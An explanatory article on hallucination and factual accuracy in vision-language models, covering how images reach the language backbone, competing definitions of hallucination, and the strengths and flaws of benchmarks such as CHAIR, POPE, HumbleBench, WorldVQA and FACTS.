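# Factual accuracy and hallucination in vision-language models

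## What counts as a factual error in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts, identify plants and answer questions about places. Some of the output is wrong, and researchers call many of the mistakes hallucinations. The term refers to output that is stated as fact but not supported by the image or by facts about the world, and it covers several kinds of error.

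*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026), a study of where errors arise in vision-language models, describes a model's answers about a photograph of Mukden Palace, a former imperial palace in the Chinese city of Shenyang. Asked which country the complex is in, the model answered "In Beijing". Asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, it replied that it was the Forbidden City. A model could also describe a fountain in a courtyard that has none, or name the palace correctly and still place it in Beijing. Distinguishing these errors requires some knowledge of how a model turns a photograph into text.

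### From photograph to sentence

The image goes first to a vision encoder, a network that turns it into a set of vectors (lists of numbers). Vo (2026) explains in the book *From Pixels to Prompts* that the encoder usually cuts the image into square patches, makes a vector from each, and then mixes information between the vectors so that each also reflects its patch's surroundings. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. It then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. Each remaining vector represents a square 56 pixels wide, so a single vector may have to represent both a small name board over a palace gate and the wall around it.

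A projector then converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words. The result is a visual token. The language model itself, usually trained on text first, is the backbone of the system. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole path compactly. The encoder E turns the image x into vectors V = E(x), the projector P turns those into visual tokens Z = P(V), and the backbone f gives an answer a to the question q with probability

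p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

emb(q) is the list of word vectors for the question, and the square brackets join the two lists end to end. The backbone processes the visual tokens as if they were words.

A vision-language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The backbone assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. After "This palace is in", the next token could begin "Beijing" or "Shenyang", and the system usually picks the more probable one. No step looks up the palace's location or compares the finished sentence with the photograph, so the answer's accuracy depends on which tokens training made probable.

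### Three designs

Models differ in how the image reaches the backbone, and in whether the backbone had already finished its text training when images arrived.

An adapter-based model connects a pretrained encoder to a finished language model through a small projector. In an extreme case, Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, which had 50 million parameters. They left unchanged both the encoder, which had about 400 million, and the language model, the text-only GLM-5.2, which had 743 billion. Most developers also update the language model on image data, as in LLaVA, a much-studied family of open models.

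A cross-attention model keeps the image vectors out of the word sequence and adds layers to the backbone that let the word vectors draw on them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such layer after every fourth self-attention layer. Together, these layers added about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) point out that only the word vectors pass through the backbone's feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, which process every token separately. This is relevant to factual accuracy because many researchers think these layers hold much of a model's stored knowledge. Inserting visual tokens into the sequence has become the dominant method, although Böhle and colleagues found that cross-attention trails it by only a few per cent on most benchmarks when the training is identical.

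A native model trains on images and text from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the standard recipe as one model trained from scratch on documents that mix images and text, and scored only on its text predictions. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, compared early and late mixing using language models of up to 3.5 billion parameters. With a fixed amount of data, early mixing preserved performance on text and late mixing favoured images, but the advantage of late mixing shrank as the models grew. They measured how well the models predict text, not how often they get facts right.

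A model described as "native" can still have a separate encoder. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that mixes images and text throughout training but uses a pretrained encoder from another system. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the whole family natively multimodal, but only the 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder. The others use one whose weights stay frozen.

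Papers label the architectures of vision-language models inconsistently. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, classify Qwen2.5-VL as native, whereas Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, classify it as adapter-based. An and colleagues call LLaVA "late fusion", but *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls it "early fusion". Venhoff and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for questions about stored facts because it reserves "native" for models trained on multimodal data from the beginning. They classify eight of the fourteen models they tested as adapter-based, five as native and one as cross-attention.

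### Stored knowledge and looked-up knowledge

If the model is shown a photograph of walls and roofs and produces the word "Shenyang" unaided, the word comes from parametric knowledge, meaning facts held in the trained weights. Lee and colleagues ran a control without images that gives a rough sense of how much a model can answer from such knowledge. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures, GLM-5.2 with its projector scored 71.4 per cent with the images and 63.6 per cent without them, while random guessing would give 26.4 per cent. The images improved scores a lot on accounting questions but not at all on art questions. The no-image score is not a pure measure of recall, because part of it must reflect clues in the wording of the questions.

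An external knowledge base is a collection of records outside the model, such as an encyclopedia or a gazetteer. Its entry for Mukden Palace, for example, includes the city. Anyone can read that line and, in a well-kept collection, see when it last changed. If the city is wrongly listed as Beijing, an editor can correct it without changing anything else.

Individual facts can't be read or dated directly from a model's weights. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and no single number records that Mukden Palace is in Shenyang. Gemma 4's pre-training data stop at January 2025, but that cutoff applies to the whole dataset and doesn't show how old the text behind any particular fact was.

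Some recent models slightly blur the distinction between parametric knowledge and looked-up knowledge. *Youtu-VL 2.0* describes a built-in table of about 8.4 billion parameters, which the model uses to look up short runs of text tokens. The table's entries are learned vectors rather than readable records, so this is still parametric knowledge. The developers switched the table off for visual tokens, because these all carry the same placeholder code whatever the picture shows. The written words "Mukden Palace" therefore trigger a lookup, but a photograph of the palace does not.

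### Contradicting the picture, contradicting the world

A faithfulness error is a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. A factual error is a statement that contradicts established knowledge about the world. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction.

The invented fountain is a faithfulness error but may not be a factual one. The palace may have a fountain in another courtyard, in which case an expert on the building who had not seen this photograph could not fault the description. "This is Mukden Palace, in Beijing" is a factual error because it names the wrong city, though nothing visible in the photograph contradicts it.

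The test of support only makes sense for claims about what is visible. The photograph does not support "in Beijing", but this does not make the claim a faithfulness error, because the photograph supports the correct answer, "in Shenyang", no better.

A statement can also be true of the world but false of the picture. If someone edits the photograph so that the palace stands on a beach, a model would make this error by saying that there is a city street outside the gate, as there is at the real palace.

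"This is the Forbidden City" is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues count describing apples as peaches as a faithfulness error, but describing the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids as a factual one, because they consider the appearance of landmarks common knowledge. In both cases the model misnames something visible. The difference seems to be how much one has to know to spot the mistake, which is a matter of degree.

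Misnaming is better treated as a failure of entity recognition, the step of working out which particular person, place, species or object the image shows. Factual recall, retrieving a stored fact about that entity, comes after it. For example, a model shown Mukden Palace might wrongly say that it is in Beijing. If the model mistook the palace for the Forbidden City, it recalled a true fact about the wrong building. If it correctly named Mukden Palace, the error was in recall, and only in this case would teaching the model where the palace is help.

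A correct answer can also hide the error. Both palaces are in China, so a model that misnamed the building could still get the country right.

### How the definition changed

Chen and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" in computer vision to work around 2000 on sharpening low-resolution images, where it was desirable because a program has to invent plausible detail. For models that describe pictures, the term came to mean a defect, and from 2018 to 2023 it mostly meant mentioning objects that are not in the image. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) notes this focus in the earlier work, including the tests CHAIR and POPE, and widens it to include wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects. The survey still takes the image as the only standard of fact, so the fountain counts as a hallucination but the misplaced, correctly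 named palace does not.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) credits the benchmark HallusionBench with the next change, which was to recast the problem as a conflict between visual evidence and a knowledge prior, meaning what the model expects from training before it takes the image into account. Sometimes the prior overrides good evidence, and sometimes the model misreads the image. "Forbidden City" could result from either, since it is the more famous palace and a weak encoder may not distinguish the two. The wording of the answer doesn't show which happened, so applying this definition requires evidence about causes, whereas the older one required only the image and the text.

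The paper by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025 and which they revised in June 2026, makes a more general proposal: a hallucination is a mismatch with a chosen reference model of the world. The definition has several parts:

- a reference world W, which fixes the possible states of affairs, the possible histories of the interaction and the rules that constrain them;
- a view V(W, x), the portion of that world relevant to the input x, which in their examples is what the model can see;
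- a conflict policy P, which decides which source prevails when sources disagree;
- a truth function T, which marks each separate claim c in the output as true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates, relative to W and P, if T marks at least one of its claims false. The reference can be a document, a database, a simulator or a photograph. Applied to the palace, with a gazetteer that includes pictures of each building, the definition gives these verdicts:

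| Claim | Photograph alone | Gazetteer alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| This courtyard has a fountain | false | unknown | false |
| This building is the Forbidden City | unknown | unknown | false |
| Mukden Palace is in Beijing | unknown | false | false |

The middle row explains why misnaming has been so awkward to classify. It takes both references to show that the name is wrong.

This scheme settles a long-running confusion by making clear that we can't tell whether "in Beijing" is a hallucination until someone states the reference. Two benchmarks that disagree about a model may simply be using different references. The scheme also clarifies what a remedy changes. For example, giving the model a gazetteer entry expands its view but doesn't change what is true.

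Several questions remain open, most of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators must still split an answer into claims and decide how to treat hedged ones, such as "probably in Beijing". No complete reference exists for open-ended questions, so Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and versioned one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The evaluation then measures consistency with that snapshot, not absolute truth. The conflict policy, which decides whether the image or the reference prevails, can also be subjective. If an image is edited to put the palace on a beach, a test of visual perception should go by the image, but a test of geography should go by the palace's real location.

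Older work on text summaries counted any unsupported statement as a hallucination, even a true one. The new definition labels an unsupported claim "unknown" and does not count it as a hallucination, unless the rules of W treat the source as complete. A photograph never shows the whole scene, so a fountain that the model places just outside the frame would be labeled "unknown".

The formula also doesn't match Liu and colleagues' explanation of it. They want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases where training has rewarded a confident answer despite uncertainty. But the formula depends only on the claims in the output. If a model wrongly guesses "Beijing" because training rewarded guessing, the formula still counts that as a hallucination.

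## How often do models err, and how is it measured?

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Kimi (2026) published results for five leading models on WorldVQA, a test in which a model has to name the particular species, building, product or film character in a picture. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 56.7 per cent, and GPT 5.5 lowest, at 38.5 per cent. These scores don't show how often models misname what people show them, because the test is hard by design. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) left out every question that all five of its trial models could answer. Other benchmarks involve similar choices, and their scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know what those choices were.

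### Counting invented objects

The earliest measures check an answer against the image alone. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It compares the objects in a model's caption with those that human annotators found in the image, and it consists of two ratios:

CHAIR_i = (mentioned objects that are not in the image) / (all mentioned objects)

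CHAIR_s = (sentences that mention such an object) / (all sentences)

Suppose a photograph of the courtyard at Mukden Palace shows two people on a bench with an umbrella, and a model writes: "Two people sit on a bench in a palace courtyard. One of them holds an umbrella, and a dog lies beside them. Behind them is a fountain." The photograph shows no dog or fountain. CHAIR covers only the 80 types of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. People, benches, umbrellas and dogs are on that list, but fountains are not. CHAIR therefore counts four objects in the caption, one of them invented, so CHAIR_i is 0.25. One of the three sentences mentions the dog, so CHAIR_s is 0.33. If fountains were on the list, the values would be 0.40 and 0.67.

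Captioning models in 2018 mostly wrote single sentences, but current models write paragraphs. Many evaluators now treat the whole answer as the unit, which gives this caption a CHAIR_s of 1. A model can also lower both ratios by writing less, so the caption "Two people" gets a perfect score of 0 on both.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced POPE, which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" It uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Half the questions are about objects that are present, and the rest are about absent objects chosen at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection ("popular"), or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). For a photograph of a dining table with no fork, an adversarial question might be "Is there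 a fork in the image?" Adversarial questions are the hardest because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will answer "yes".

Accuracy on such a test may not reveal that a model answers "yes" too often. The table shows three hypothetical models, each answering 100 questions about objects that are present and 100 about objects that are not. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes").

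| Share of "yes" answers | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 40 | 80% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 60 | 0 | 80% | 0.75 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the first reports 40 objects that aren't there and the last reports none. F1, which papers often report as the main result, ranks the first above the last even though it hallucinates more. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 came close to doing this, so they also reported the share of "yes" answers.

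AMBER, from Junyang Wang and colleagues (2023), combines the two approaches on 1,004 images. Its yes/no questions cover attributes and relations as well as objects. For written descriptions, it also measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that the model mentions. If annotators had listed six objects in the courtyard and the caption named three, coverage would be 50 per cent. Coverage would also show that the two-word caption leaves objects out.

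Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) argued in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* that direct questions about objects no longer challenged models such as Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. In one of their examples, a model correctly said that a picture contained no person, but went wrong when asked about the person's position. Their benchmark has 90,000 pairs of images and prompts of this indirect kind, and the eleven models they tested performed close to chance on most types of prompt. Developers have also moved away from CHAIR, POPE and AMBER, which appear in neither Kimi's results for July 2026 nor those that Qwen, another Chinese developer, published for its model Qwen3.8-27B.

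### Claims, pairs and "none of the above"

An object list can't capture a wrong colour or position. FaithScore (Jing et al., 2023) addresses this by checking atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false separately. A language model picks out the descriptive parts of an answer, leaving aside opinions and background, and splits them into these claims. "Two tourists stand beside a red gate" becomes "there are two tourists", "there is a gate", "the gate is red" and "the tourists are beside the gate". A second model checks each claim against the image, and the score is the share that pass. If the gate is green, this sentence scores 3/4. If the language model had kept "there is a red gate" as one claim, the score would have been 2/3, so two FaithScore results may differ partly because of how the answers were split.

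HallusionBench (Guan et al., 2023) has 346 images and 1,129 questions, many of which apply to both an original image and an edited version with a different answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly both times. Always answering "yes" would get half the single questions right but none of the pairs with opposite answers, and random guessing would get 25 per cent of pairs right. GPT-4V, the best model in the 2023 tests, got 31.42 per cent of the question pairs right. Later benchmarks such as VLMBias and CounterCount use altered images for a narrower purpose, to create conflicts between what an image shows and what a model learned in training.

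A multiple-choice question usually includes the right answer, so a model can do well by choosing the least implausible option. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a benchmark of 22,831 questions about objects, attributes and relations, each with "None of the above" as a fifth option. The models tested were open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored highest at 73.46 per cent, followed by Qwen2.5-VL at 72.20 per cent. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

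Tong and colleagues then removed the correct option wherever it was one of the first four, so "None of the above" was always the right answer. Guessing would still give 20 to 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL scored 28.89 per cent, and GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored only 0.06 per cent, so it almost never chose that option. Cambrian, the weakest model on the ordinary questions, scored highest, at 60.68 per cent.

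The models may still be able to reject all the options. When Tong and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise, Qwen2.5-VL chose "None of the above" 90.53 per cent of the time. It seems to reject the options when the image shows nothing, but to choose a plausible wrong one when the image shows a real scene. InternVL3 scored 70.19 per cent on the ordinary questions but only 37.75 per cent with noise. All of these are small models from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones may behave differently.

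### Tests of factual knowledge

Testing factual knowledge requires questions that can't be answered from the picture alone. OK-VQA (Marino and colleagues, 2019) has about 14,000 such questions on everyday photographs, but many need only common sense. Two benchmarks from 2023 test detailed facts about particular things, such as the year a building was completed. InfoSeek, from Yang Chen and colleagues, combines over a million machine-generated questions with 8,900 written by people. Encyclopedic VQA, from Mensink and colleagues, has 221,000 question-answer pairs about species and landmarks. PaLI, a Google model that held the best result on OK-VQA at the time, answered 13.0 per cent of the Encyclopedic VQA questions correctly.

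More recent tests are much smaller, and their makers checked them more closely. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,025 questions in Chinese and English, each with one short answer that should not change over time. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 52.8 per cent correct. GPT-4o answered 47.2 per cent correctly and 45.0 per cent incorrectly, and did not attempt 7.8 per cent. Overall scores reflect more than factual knowledge, because some questions are about logic, counting or reading text.

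WorldVQA, which came out in January 2026, is narrower. Its 3,500 questions ask almost entirely for names: which bird, which temple, which airline's logo. Zhou and colleagues excluded images containing text that gives away the answer. They also discarded near-duplicates of images in two large public collections and took replacements from video, so that a model could not succeed by having memorised the same picture with its caption. Their results from January 2026 include these:

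| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 29.3% |

These totals leave out pictures of well-known people, because the commercial models refused to name so many of them.

The last two rows show that a model can raise its accuracy by answering more often. GPT-5.2 got more questions right than GPT-5.1 mainly because it attempted more of them; it was hardly more reliable when it answered. It also gave wrong answers to 66.6 per cent of all questions, against 59.2 for GPT-5.1, so anyone who minds a wrong name more than a missing one might prefer the older model. Zhou and colleagues also report an F-score, which still favours GPT-5.2, by 28.7 to 26.7. They describe it as combining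 how often a model attempts an answer with how often its attempts succeed, but their numbers match the harmonic mean of the first and last columns, 2 × 24.5 × 29.3 / (24.5 + 29.3) = 26.7 for GPT-5.1. The F-score in *SimpleVQA* works the same way.

WorldVQA counts some true answers as wrong because they are too general. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise, the grader marks "dog" as incorrect, and Zhou and colleagues found that models often gave such general answers for plants and animals. Strict grading is sensible in a test of knowledge, since a model could otherwise score well by staying vague, but it means that the error rate includes more than factual errors. Zhou and colleagues identify nature and culture as the weak subjects, but in their results Gemini 3 Pro did worst on places and buildings, and Claude Opus 4.5 on entertainment.

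In a separate run, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The measure here is expected calibration error, which sorts the N answers into groups B_m by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model would have an error of zero if it were right 70 per cent of the time when it stated 70 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro had 44.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95 per cent confidence in more than 85 per cent of its answers, but it was right less than half the time.

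Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, also built WorldVQA. Its July 2026 scores for the models come from a variant of the test called "WorldVQA ForceAnswer". The name suggests that a model must always answer, but the company doesn't define the variant, so the rise from 46.3 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 51.0 per cent for Kimi K3 can't safely be read as progress.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Multimodal tests longer answers. It is one of four sets of tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) and has 1,522 questions about images, which range from identifying a locomotive to describing a mural or reading a chart. For each question, people wrote a list of facts and marked some as essential. A language model then checks that the answer covers the essential facts and that it doesn't contradict the list, common knowledge or the image. An answer counts as accurate only if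 it passes both checks.

In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had 46.9 per cent accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro 46.1 and GPT-5 44.1. The margins of error are about ±3.6 points, so the order of these three means little. The separate verdicts on coverage and contradiction are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7 per cent of its answers, so about a fifth of all its answers (67.7 − 46.9 = 20.8 per cent) covered them but failed because of a contradiction. The same share for Grok 4 was 32.1 per cent. One answer about the mural described every essential feature correctly but got the position and colour of the artist's signature wrong. GPT-5 covered less than the Gemini models but also contradicted less.

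Google DeepMind (2025) noted in December that models generally scored lower on the image questions than on the other parts of the FACTS benchmark. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on text questions answered from memory rose from 63.2 to 76.4 per cent, but accuracy on image questions did not change.

### Faulty questions and unreliable judges

Many benchmarks inherit their answers from older datasets. POPE takes COCO's labels as the truth, so if an annotator overlooked a handbag under a bench, a model that correctly reports it loses a point. When Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the POPE images for *RePOPE*, the ranking of the models changed noticeably. Chart and mathematics benchmarks also contain wrong reference answers. Qwen's developers corrected a small number of them in CharXiv and MathVision before calculating scores for Qwen3.8-27B. This makes the new scores more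 accurate, but not strictly comparable with other developers' results on the uncorrected versions.

Machine-written questions need heavy editing. For HumbleBench, GPT-4-Turbo produced 41,843 questions from existing image labels and short descriptions by another model. Human checkers deleted 45 per cent of them and changed a further 11 per cent. A benchmark built the same way without this step could contain thousands of questions that are unclear or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

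Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked whether hallucinations written by people could replace real model errors for testing detectors, which are programs that find errors in a model's output. Real errors go out of date as developers replace the models, and a detector may learn the quirks of one model rather than how to recognise an error. They gathered 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 answers in which human writers had deliberately included a mistake, such as a wrong count or an invented object. Three annotators marked the errors in each answer.

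The annotators agreed most on the human-written answers and least on randomly chosen model answers. Mickus and colleagues also found that the human-written errors had a similar overall distribution to the models' errors and gave a reasonable indication of how well detectors work. They conclude that human-written examples are a viable substitute for model answers. The higher agreement partly results from the design, though, because the writers aimed for one type of error per answer, and deliberate mistakes are easier to spot than accidental ones. People wrote only 400 of the 1,600 answers. The rest are machine translations of these into the study's other languages, which people checked and corrected.

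The annotators also had to mark any factual claim they could not verify from the image, even a true one such as "Mukden Palace is in Shenyang". A detector that learned this rule would flag true claims.

Most of the factual benchmarks use a language model as judge, and how well this works depends on the length of the answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 160 of their judge's decisions by hand and disagreed with three. With a sample of that size, the true rate of disagreement could be around 5 per cent, which is still small compared with the gaps between most of the models. Even with short answers, the grading rules can let errors through. In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference answer is "High winds" and the model's answer is that the picture most likely shows a tornado or a powerful hurricane. This counts as correct because a tornado is a more specific kind of high wind,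 so a model would gain a point for a made-up detail if the picture showed an ordinary gale.

Long answers are much harder to judge. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared the FACTS judge with human annotators. When the judge flagged a contradiction, the annotators agreed only 63.4 per cent of the time. It flagged 78.3 per cent of the contradictions the annotators found. These figures imply that the judge flagged nearly a quarter more contradictions than the annotators did (78.3 / 63.4 = 1.24), so the published scores may somewhat understate the models' accuracy.

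One published FACTS example shows how a judge can raise a false alarm. A model was asked to identify a locomotive in a photograph and say what year "it" was introduced. The reference answer gives 1949 for this engine. The model replied that the engine belongs to a line introduced in 1939 and that the manufacturer built this one in 1945, and the judge found that both dates contradicted the reference. But the line, General Motors' FT series, was introduced in 1939, and the question did not make clear whether "it" meant the series or the individual engine.

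Simpler methods have their own weaknesses. Seth and colleagues sorted free-text answers into "yes" and "no" by searching for words such as "no", "not" and "never", and reported that the results generally correlated well with GPT-4o's judgments. But a word search would count "Without the car, the street would not look so busy" as a "no" because it contains "not", even though the reply assumes there is a car, which may not be true.

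### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Consider a benchmark that shows pictures of buildings and asks for the city. A model can answer correctly by recognising the building and recalling its location, or by getting lucky after a failure of recognition. Let r be the share of buildings that it recognises, k the share of those whose city it recalls, and g the share of unrecognised buildings for which it gives the right city anyway. Then

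accuracy = r·k + (1 − r)·g

Suppose g, the chance of answering correctly without recognising the building, is zero. A model that recognises 90 per cent of the buildings and recalls the city for 60 per cent of those will score 54 per cent, and so will a model with those two rates reversed. Their scores are equal even though the first needs more facts and the second needs better recognition. If the question asks for the country instead, lucky answers become more common, as with the two Chinese palaces. With g at 50 per cent and the other values unchanged, the first model scores 59 per cent and the second 74. Questions that a model can answer without the image distort the total further.

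Some benchmarks test each step of answering a question separately. *SimpleVQA*, for example, pairs a question about the year a pictured person was born with the simpler question of who the person is. In *VisualSimpleQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored the visual and language parts of 15 models separately and found much room for improvement in both.

WorldVQA removes the second step by requiring only the name, which rules out some explanations for an error but not all. A model that can't name a Chestnut Shortwing, one of the birds in the test, may have missed its distinguishing markings, or may have detected them but never learned the bird's name. Other results from Kimi's July 2026 tests hint at which problem matters more. PerceptionBench is Kimi's own unpublished test of basic visual perception, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version of the college-level picture questions in MMMU.

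| Model | WorldVQA ForceAnswer | PerceptionBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 81.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.0 | 58.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 41.8 | 59.7 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1 | 47.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 38.5 | 55.8 | 81.2 |

GPT 5.6 Sol scores highest on perception and on the college-level questions, but it is 15 points behind Claude Fable 5 at naming things. If PerceptionBench measures what Kimi intends, poor perception can't explain that gap, and the more likely cause is a difference in what the models have learned to recognise. Claude Opus 4.8 is weak at both perception and naming.

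Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. GPT-4o got 47.2 per cent on SimpleVQA in February 2025, a little over 60 per cent on VisualSimpleQA in March 2025, and 22.2 per cent on WorldVQA in January 2026. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were chosen.

For SimpleVQA, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four trial models, including GPT-4o, got it wrong, so those models could average at most 75 per cent on the trial answers. Zhou and colleagues selected questions more strictly for WorldVQA. For 28 per cent of the final questions, none of the five trial models was right, and for another 41 per cent, only one or two were. The remaining 31 per cent, labelled "easy", had at most four correct answers each. The published categories do not say where questions with exactly three correct answers went, but even if every question in the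 middle group had three and every easy one had four, the trial models would average only 0.41 × 3/5 + 0.31 × 4/5, or about 49 per cent. The selection therefore made a result of about 50 per cent likely, although Zhou and colleagues present the fact that no model passed 50 per cent as a sign of how far models have to go. The order of the models is more informative than their scores, but the selection may have affected the order a little too, because Gemini 3 Pro, which came first, also helped to decide which images were clear enough to include.

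Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on POPE, 20 per cent on HumbleBench and close to zero on a test that asks for a bird's name. CHAIR is calculated over objects or sentences, FaithScore over claims, and FACTS accuracy over whole answers, where a single error can make the whole answer count as wrong. If each claim in a long answer had a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims would contain at least one error 45 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^30). The same model could then be described as 98 per cent accurate by claim or 55 per cent accurate by answer.

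## Where does the model's knowledge come from, and where is it stored?

A model can learn what Mukden Palace looks like and which city it is in from different data and at different times, so it may have one piece of knowledge without the other.

### What each kind of data can teach

Training usually begins with text alone. The language-model backbone can learn from encyclopedia articles, news and forum posts where Mukden Palace is and who built it, before the model has processed any images.

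Models also learn facts about appearance from text. People write that chickens have two legs, and a model can learn this without processing a picture of a chicken. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024) tested how much of this knowledge text-only models have by having them write code that draws objects and scenes. A vision system trained on these drawings also worked on natural photographs.

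It is harder to say where a visual fact came from once a model has trained on images as well as text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which introduced the VLMBias benchmark, assumes that models learned how many legs animals have from both. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) puts more weight on text. It attributes a model's answer that a three-legged dog has four legs to general statements like "lions have manes", which are very common in language.

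In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) separated the training stages in more than 100 controlled experiments. They trained language models on different mixes of text, attached a vision encoder, and then trained the combined models on images. Results improved steadily as the share of text about code, mathematics and science rose to about 75 per cent. A small amount of text describing objects, colours and positions was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The effects were modest, with average accuracy on visual questions ranging only from 30.7 to 32.7 per cent across the mixes in their main search. The benchmarks also test reading, counting and scientific reasoning more than facts about particular entities, so the experiments are better evidence of where skills come from than of where facts come from.

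Image-caption pairs connect an appearance to a name. A photograph with the caption "Mukden Palace" lets a model link a pattern in the visual tokens to what it has learned about the palace from text. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes captions as crucial for this link. The model's developers also used interleaved data, which are documents with pictures between passages of text. These documents cover a wider range of material and may put a photograph of the palace beside its history, but they are noisier because the paragraph nearest a picture may be about something else.

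Captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. Someone posting a photograph from a match, for example, is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They searched training data for words about number, position, time and negation, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. In LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, an estimated 1.7 per cent of captions gave a count and 0.1 per cent a spatial relation, while 3.2 per cent contained the word "black". A model can therefore learn from text that chickens have two legs but get little practice at counting the legs in a particular picture. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem, but asking annotators to include the missing details helped.

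Instruction tuning, usually the last stage, trains the model on questions with suitable answers. It teaches the model how to answer, for example by giving a name rather than describing the street when asked "Which city is this in?" It also affects perception. When Han and colleagues removed the perception examples from this stage, scores fell most on general questions about images and on reading text and charts. The division between the stages isn't strict, because the instruction examples can also contain new facts. It is even less clear in native models, which learn from text and images together.

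### How gaps in the data become gaps in knowledge

A few famous entities appear often in training images, while most appear rarely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a training dataset covering more than a dozen categories of entity, including animals, landmarks and food. The developers included obscure entities but sampled prominent ones more heavily. This gives broad coverage, but a model trained this way is still trained on more examples of the Forbidden City than of a lesser-known palace.

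A model can also know what something is without knowing much about it. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CulturalBind, a benchmark of 1,090 cultural concepts such as dishes, festivals and musical instruments. Given only their names, GPT-5.2 correctly described 90.5 per cent of the concepts, but it scored 67.7 on more detailed questions, such as where a wind instrument called the nadaswaram is commonly played at weddings. For Gemma 3 27B the scores were 82.8 and 52.2.

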